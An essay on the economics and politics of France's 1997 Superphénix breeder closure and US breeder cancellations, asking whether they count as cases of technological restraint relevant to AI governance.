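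In its 1996 annual report the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, found that the plant had cost 34.4 billion francs by the end of 1994. Assuming the plant would run until 2001, the court expected another 27.4 billion in costs for financing, spent fuel, waste and dismantling. Operating the plant cost another 1.7 billion a year. With two years of operation, the total comes to about 65 billion francs, before subtracting about 1 billion for electricity sold. The head of NERSA's management also put the total at 65 billion, of which EDF would pay 38 billion.

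The estimated cost of dismantling rose sharply once closure was certain, from about 5 billion francs, EDF's estimate in the mid-1990s, to 13 to 15 billion by early 1998. The 16.5 billion francs sometimes quoted for the closure is slightly above that range. Schneider reports the same number as the CEA's figure for direct construction costs, which are separate from closure costs.

### The government's reasons

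François Sauvadet, an opposition deputy, asked the industry ministry for its reasons for closing Superphénix and the scientific studies behind them. The ministry replied that the decision was "absolutely not motivated by safety reasons" but by economic considerations (Sauvadet 1997, *Question écrite n° 3423*). It cited no studies or figures. The rest of the reply concerned jobs, dismantling and the future of research.

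The ministry gave a fuller answer in February 1998, in its reply to Micaux's *Question écrite n° 7799*. It first cited a promise that Jospin had made in his presidential campaign, two years before the agreement with the Greens. It then argued that France had enough ordinary reactors, that uranium was plentiful, and that the prototype had been hard to master and had cost far more than expected.

The environment ministry was more open about the politics and gave more weight to safety. In her foreword to the memorandum, Voynet called the closure a political decision that honoured an agreement put to the voters. The ministry accepted that none of the plant's accidents had been serious for nuclear safety, but argued that a society tolerates some risk from a plant it needs and should tolerate less as the plant becomes less useful. Superphénix held over 5,000 tonnes of sodium, and in parts of the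 core boiling sodium would have increased the reactor's power. Once the breeder had no economic future, removing these hazards was a further reason to close it.

The two ministries can both be right. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that the government would have closed the plant for safety reasons alone if it had been cheap and useful.

Parliament held its own inquiry in 1998. Robert Galley, a Gaullist deputy, had proposed it, and Christian Bataille, a Socialist, wrote the report. Bataille had made clear in March that he was not pleased with the closure. But in his *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution (n° 700)* (1998) he judged that the plant would probably have closed well before the planned date of 2016 anyway, because prospectors had found abundant uranium, ordinary nuclear fuel had improved, and demand had slackened. He also doubted that the waste research needed another twenty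 years.

The environment ministry's answer to Muselier in *Question écrite n° 7972* states that the inquiry reported on 25 June and found the closure "irresistible". The ministry had an interest in that finding, but Schneider quotes a passage from the report that supports it on cost, in which the deputies wrote that nobody seemed to dispute the audit court's view that the breeder had been a financial failure. The deputies also criticised how the project had started, with a very short public inquiry and a government decree issued after construction had begun.

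### Whether proliferation mattered

France had more reason than most countries to connect breeders with weapons. Schneider cites evidence that the military use of Phénix began in 1978, and that in 1986 officials dropped the idea of using Superphénix the same way. General Jean Thiry, who had run the French nuclear test sites, defended Superphénix in 1987 because it offered plutonium of "extraordinary military quality". The possibility of military use had worried people in Germany, whose utilities were partners in the plant.

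None of this appears among the government's reasons in the two industry ministry replies. The environment ministry's memorandum briefly discusses how civilian plutonium can help a country build weapons and the danger that someone might divert fresh fuel to make a crude bomb, but its conclusions on safety are based on accidents. Voynet raised the subject before the Assemblée nationale in 2023, when she questioned whether it made sense to separate plutonium at great expense despite the risk of terrorism, but she did not give it as the reason for the closure.

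The government's other decisions are better evidence. It kept reprocessing used fuel, let Phénix run until 2004, and introduced mixed plutonium–uranium fuel in ten additional ordinary reactors, despite the moratorium in the Socialist–Green agreement. A government worried about plutonium would probably not have expanded its use. Fear of proliferation seems to have had almost no influence in France, although it had at least helped to delay Clinch River in the United States.

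### The case against closure

Opponents of the closure argued in 1998 that France was throwing away a lead in research, which Accoyer put at fifteen years in *Question écrite n° 9496*. They could cite the report of a commission under the physicist Raymond Castaing, published by Vie publique, which had concluded in June 1996 that Superphénix could make "decisive contributions" to improving the technology and safety of fast reactors.

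The environment ministry replied that the commission had answered the wrong question. Experiments were possible at Superphénix, but the law on nuclear waste did not require that particular reactor, and other facilities suited some of the work better. One member, the physicist Raymond Sené, had resigned from the commission over its conclusions. The government moved the research to Phénix, which was smaller and easier to adapt for experiments. This was a reasonable solution for waste research, but Phénix could not test how a full-size breeder would behave.

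The argument resumed in 2022, when the National Assembly opened an inquiry into France's loss of energy independence. Yves Bréchet, a former high commissioner for atomic energy, told it that abandoning fast reactors symbolised the disappearance of the "strategist state" (Bréchet (2022), in *Audition à l'assemblée nationale*). Another witness told the Assembly that closing Superphénix had made sense only in a political context, as the Greens' first step towards dismantling the whole nuclear industry.

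Jospin appeared before the inquiry on 31 January 2023. Antoine Armand, who was writing its report, said that every witness asked about the closure, except the former environment minister Corinne Lepage, had found no industrial grounds for it. Another deputy disputed this summary. Armand also wondered how a new government could have studied the matter in the two and a half weeks between the election and the announcement. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Lionel Jospin* (2023), Jospin answered that his advisers and ministers were capable of assessing it in that time. He said that the reasons were above all industrial and that the closure had never been a condition of the agreement with the Greens. The Greens had 8 of the 314 deputies in his majority, and the other four parties in it supported nuclear power.

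The number of deputies each party had does not settle the matter, because a small party can care more about one reactor than its larger partners do. Jospin admitted that Superphénix was not a central concern for the Socialists. The inquiry's chairman said that the finance minister, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, had wanted to keep the plant. Voynet said that she had inspired and supported the decision to close it but had not taken it herself.

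The deputy Jean-Philippe Tanguy made the economic case for keeping the plant. About 35 billion francs had already been invested, closing it would cost another 10 to 16 billion, and Superphénix had just had its best year. He argued that all prototypes have problems at first, and that this one was closed while its faults were being corrected. He estimated that it could have earned 300 to 400 million francs over 40 years.

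Tanguy was right that money already spent should not count against a plant. What matters is whether future revenue would exceed future costs:

yearly result = electricity sold × price − yearly running cost

The environment ministry valued Superphénix's electricity at 0.25 francs per kilowatt-hour, EDF's average cost of nuclear generation. At that price, the plant's output in 1996, its best year, was worth about 850 million francs. This nearly covered direct running costs, which the ministry put at about 1 billion francs a year, excluding fuel and special maintenance. Using the audit court's figure of 1.7 billion, the plant would have lost about 850 million.

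To break even, Superphénix needed a load factor of about 38 percent using the ministry's cost figures, or 65 percent using the court's. It had never exceeded about 31 percent in a calendar year. It could have reached the lower target, and it still held a partly used core that its owners had already paid for. But another long breakdown would have cancelled out several years of small gains. Staying open would also not have avoided most of the closure costs, because the owners would have had to dismantle the plant eventually.

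Few of those paying for Superphénix seem to have wanted it to continue. Voynet recalled that the foreign partners were relieved, since the German, Belgian and Dutch group had been considering withdrawal and the Italians saw no use for the research. They accepted cheap surplus electricity as compensation. Schneider adds that in 1998 one of EDF's five most senior directors asked him to tell Voynet that she had a lot of support inside the company. Both recollections come from people who favoured the closure, but the partners' lack of interest fits Germany's decision to abandon its own breeder in 1991.

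The poor economics explain why France built no more breeders after Superphénix, but they did not force the government to close it in June 1997. The government could have run the plant for a few more years at a modest loss, and coalition politics probably decided the date. A different government might have restarted the reactor, though the conservatives had not signed the necessary decree.

### ASTRID

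According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bernard Bigot* (2014), the CEA took up ASTRID in 2010, as a demonstration project intended to revive research on sodium-cooled fast reactors. France abandoned the project in 2019, under President Emmanuel Macron.

Jospin defended himself by citing the end of ASTRID and the failure of breeders to prosper in any Western country. Tanguy replied that the other democracies had not carried on because France was so far ahead, and that Japan's research had depended on the French programme. His argument does not fit the dates for the United States, Germany and Britain, which had all given up their main breeder projects by 1994, before France decided to close Superphénix. The Socialist–Green agreement also cannot explain the end of ASTRID, which a different government decided 22 years later.

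## Do the breeder cancellations belong among the cases of restraint cited for AI?

People debating AI use past cases of restraint as a reference class, a set of examples for judging how likely restraint is with AI. The breeder seems an obvious candidate because two countries with strong nuclear industries abandoned it after spending billions. But researchers who collect such cases disagree about how much the reasons for a cancellation matter.

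### How AI researchers choose their cases

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* defines these as cases where people had strong incentives to pursue a technology but held back out of concern about harms that would not soon fall on them, such as risks to distant people. If a government drops a project only because it costs too much, the case does not qualify. The group has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and it lists eleven more cases as plausible.

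The nuclear study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), goes country by country. Jeffrey Heninger, its main author, counts Germany and Italy, which closed their reactors, and the United States, where regulation made new ones too expensive. To estimate what the United States gives up, he assumes that under different rules nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, and he supposes that nuclear power replaces coal for a fifth of that:

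yearly saving = 4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion

Burning less coal would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Heninger writes that France is "definitely not" a case of restraint, because it gets 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power.

That verdict does not settle the question of Superphénix, because a country can embrace ordinary reactors and still reject breeders. The American verdict is weak for a different reason, which is that Heninger does not know whether activists used regulation to hold nuclear power back or regulators had no incentive to help build it. The group's definition depends on the decision-makers' concerns, so it is a stretch to count the United States without knowing those concerns.

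Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, considers a wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. His examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned because of both risk and cost. In online comments, Maas said his survey had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis. Neither AI Impacts' list nor Maas's essay mentions the breeder.

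Maas warns that people underestimate how common restraint has been. They remember the dangerous weapons that states built and forget the ones that states dropped. When they learn of an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked. He accepts that cost or technical failure was sometimes the real reason a technology was abandoned.

One reader of the essay had the opposite worry, that Maas was treating ordinary technical failures as choices. Maas had written that early electric cars lost out because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the reader thought weak batteries were a far likelier cause. Another reader replied that cultural and technical causes are hard to separate, because a technology that people reject for cultural reasons also attracts less investment. Clinch River partly supports this reply, since Carter's delay added to the cost that later helped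 defeat the plant, but the delay did not cause the low price of uranium.

Maas thinks that history should make people somewhat less pessimistic about restraint. Heninger goes further in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, arguing that regulation has stopped progress in single industries for about 50 years without a police state or general stagnation, and that it could do the same to AI. He mentions several abandoned nuclear ideas, including the use of nuclear explosions in construction, but not breeders.

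A list of successes cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the failures. Sandberg considers both successes and failures in *Differential Technology Development*. American export controls did not stop the spread of encryption in the 1990s, and decades of drug laws have not stopped drug use. He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. All three conditions largely held for the American breeder by 1983 and for the French one by 1997, so both were easy to stop.

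### Four tests

The first two tests below follow AI Impacts' definition. The other two ask whether a decision had lasting effects.

| Test | Carter's policy, 1977 | Clinch River, 1983 | Superphénix, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the technology worth a great deal to the decider? | Probably not. Advisers told Carter that a long delay would cost little. | No. Uranium was too cheap for the fuel savings to cover the extra construction cost. | No. Even in its best year, its electricity did not cover its running costs. |
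| Did concern for harm to others decide the matter? | Probably, though lower forecasts made the decision easier. | No. Cost won over the undecided conservatives. | No. Poor economics and coalition politics did. |
| Did the decision hold? | No. Reagan reversed it, though no company seriously tried to resume reprocessing. | Yes. No American demonstration plant replaced it. | Yes. France also dropped its successor, ASTRID. |
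| Did others follow? | Mostly not. The strongest foreign programmes continued. | Germany and Britain had stopped by 1994. Russia, India and Japan went on. | Japan later closed its Monju reactor. Russia, India and China went on. |

The breeder does worst on the first test. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1974 forecasts made it look immensely valuable, but the people making each decision had good reason by then to think otherwise. AI Impacts raises a related problem with its own cases in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, where its biggest doubt is whether anyone in a position to act could have captured the value. Cleaner air, for example, benefits the public more than the owner of a reactor. It is doubtful that even the public would have gained from the breeder.

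Carter's policy is the best candidate, because he acted mainly out of concern about proliferation. Maas's warning also applies to it. Carter took some risk, since uranium might have become scarce, but he expected to give up little, so the policy is a weak example of resisting temptation. The other two decisions don't meet AI Impacts' definition. All three fit Maas's broader definition about as well as nuclear-powered aircraft do.

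### Breeder programmes in 2026

India made the most recent advance when its 500-megawatt prototype breeder first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026). India has little uranium but plenty of thorium, which breeders can convert into fissile uranium-233. The technology is therefore worth more to India than it was to the United States or France.

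The project has also had the usual delays and cost overruns. Construction began in 2004, and planners expected the reactor to start in 2010. Its estimated cost has risen from 34.9 billion to 81.8 billion rupees, according to *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which also published Cochran and colleagues' critical history of breeders. The plant that will reprocess the reactor's fuel should open in December 2029, 15 years late. In 2008 the government planned to have five more breeders running by 2020, according to Nuclear News' *India’s PFBR attains criticality at last* (2026). It now plans six, starting with a pair at Kalpakkam.

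A reactor can also sustain a chain reaction before it is ready to supply power. After the April announcement, Nuclear Engineering International expected months of low-power experiments before the regulator could approve commercial operation. The operator was still arranging its connection to the grid. DT Next's *BHAVINI seeks transmission line operation before PFBR deadline* reports that a regional power forum advised it to submit schedules for feeding in electricity by November 2026.

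Russia has the longest record with fast reactors. *FR World Status* (Kriventsev, 2025) lists two large sodium-cooled reactors there: the 600-megawatt BN-600, running since 1980, and the 880-megawatt BN-800, running since 2015. The BN-600 uses uranium fuel, so its long service is weaker evidence about a plutonium economy than it seems. IntelliNews' *Russia plans to build nine fast neutron nuclear power units by 2042* reports that these nine would be in addition to the existing units. The next large one, the BN-1200M, was still in site preparation in 2026, according to NucNet's *Focus on design documentation as Russia continues preparations for Beloyarsk BN-1200 FBR* (2026). The Russian state nuclear company Rosatom gives 2027 for the first concrete in *Fast reactors*.

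China has run a 20-megawatt experimental reactor since 2011. Sources differ on the status of its much larger CFR-600. Kriventsev lists it as operating since 2023, but IntelliNews' *Russia launches a revolutionary industrial-scale closed fuel cycle reactor* gives 2026 as the expected completion date.

Japan gave up Monju, its prototype breeder, in 2016. In *Fast Breeder Reactors*, Macfarlane (2019) mentions a sodium fire and a fuel rod problem. As of August 2025, Japan still planned to restart Joyo, a small experimental fast reactor, in 2026.

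In the United States, TerraPower recently began building Natrium, a sodium-cooled fast reactor. But Natrium will run on enriched uranium and will not breed plutonium, so it does not revive the plan behind Clinch River.

Supporters say that these programmes refute the claim that breeders failed. The world now has more than 500 reactor-years of experience with fast reactors. One supporter quoted in Nuclear Engineering International says that "the capability is no longer hypothetical" and that the open question is whether the industry can expand it safely and economically. That was also the question in 1983 and 1997, when few people doubted that a breeder could run.

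Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, takes the opposite view. She counts 26 sodium-cooled fast reactors in eight countries over 70 years, at a cost of more than $100 billion, and notes that most had operating problems. She thinks governments keep paying because the idea of a reactor that makes its own fuel is so appealing, and because supporters have shifted their case for it from scarce uranium to nuclear waste and climate change. If she is right, poor economics alone does not end a breeder programme, and the American and French cancellations took some political effort.

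Supporters could reply that the cancellations themselves kept breeders expensive. AI Impacts makes this argument about ordinary reactors, whose cost at first fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. Superphénix cost 2.58 times as much per kilowatt as a light-water reactor. If each doubling cut the cost by a fraction r, and light-water reactors got no cheaper, breeders would catch up after n doublings, where

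2.58 × (1 − r)ⁿ = 1

With a 10 percent cut, n is 9, which means about 512 plants the size of Superphénix, while with a 20 percent cut, 19 plants would be enough. No country has built breeders fast enough to show which cut is more realistic, so the people who cancelled them may have given up more than they thought. The cancellations would still not be resisted temptations, because those people did not believe they were giving up much.

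### Which of the breeder's features AI shares

Maas names four features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: a long development with an uncertain payoff, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. In 2022 he thought AI lacked these features or had them only weakly.

Breeders had most of them. They were still not in commercial use after six decades of work, and Superphénix earned back only a tiny fraction of its cost. One vote in the Senate could end Clinch River because the government was paying for nearly all of it. Public opposition was strong in France but weaker in the United States.

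AI differs from breeders most in having products that many customers already pay for. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Its rival OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and OpenAI an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, so the final payoff is still uncertain, as it was for breeders. But AI companies' customers would object if the products disappeared.

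AI also involves much larger sums than fast reactors did. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is almost nine times Macfarlane's figure for seven decades of fast reactors in eight countries, although her figure mixes dollars from different years. When AI Impacts drew its lessons from nuclear power, annual funding for the whole AI industry was on the order of $100 billion.

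No single institution controls AI, but a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could use this concentration of supply to limit training, since a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, though it can run on a few once trained. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse.

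One of the five is progress in algorithms, which cuts the computing power needed for a given ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years, developers could train an equally capable model with 1/27 of the computing power at the lower rate, or 1/216,000 at the higher rate. A legal limit on the computing power used in training would have to keep falling to stay as effective. Heninger replies that this progress would slow sharply under a long halt, because money and researchers would move elsewhere.

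Another of the five is the release of a dangerous model, because anyone can copy software and no inspector can verify that every copy has been deleted. Reactors are easier to stop for good. Nobody could have copied Superphénix, and other countries would have noticed if France had restarted it.

Public aversion is the feature that AI now shares most clearly, so Maas's judgement on this point is out of date. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

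### Carter's example and Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Like Carter, Amodei acted without waiting for rivals to agree and let smaller-scale research continue.

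*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. The figure is only a forecast, but it raises the question Frank Press put to Carter in 1977 about whether stopping alone was useful.

Carter was in a stronger position than Anthropic, because his policy had no end date and he could refuse some countries permission to reprocess American fuel, while Anthropic has no comparable power over its competitors. Even so, his example did not persuade the countries with the strongest breeder programmes. It is too early to know whether any of Anthropic's competitors will follow it, but Carter's experience is a reason to doubt that example alone will persuade them.

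AI Impacts points out that this matters more for AI than for nuclear power. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a country that builds fewer of them reduces the danger even if others keep building them. If a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, partial success would not be enough.

### Whether nuclear history transfers to AI

Some critics think comparing AI to nuclear technology is a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. Governments can withhold plutonium, but AI has no ingredient they can control in the same way, because smugglers move chips and better algorithms reduce the need for them. And a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI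 becomes more useful gradually.

The first two objections apply to the breeder as well as to the bomb. The third matters less for the breeder, because its value was also a matter of degree, depending on the price of uranium and the cost of construction.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts that the two fields differ greatly but finds that researchers use the comparison in ways that do not require close similarity. They use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to make bold proposals easier to discuss, and to identify policies that are unlikely to work. Differences between the fields can help with the last of these, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

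The breeder cancellations are useful as a warning about trying to stop a technology by example, but they are much weaker evidence that countries can give up something they badly want. Breeders were easy to see, expensive and declining in value, and Carter's example still failed abroad. A government that tried to stop AI by example would start from a worse position on all three counts.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and that states adopted the controls they could agree on even when stricter ones existed. She rejects the common argument against comparing AI with nuclear technology that only nuclear technology has a clear line of this kind. The dispute over reprocessing, which Carter saw as a step towards the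 bomb and West Germany and Japan saw as a normal part of nuclear power, fits her account.
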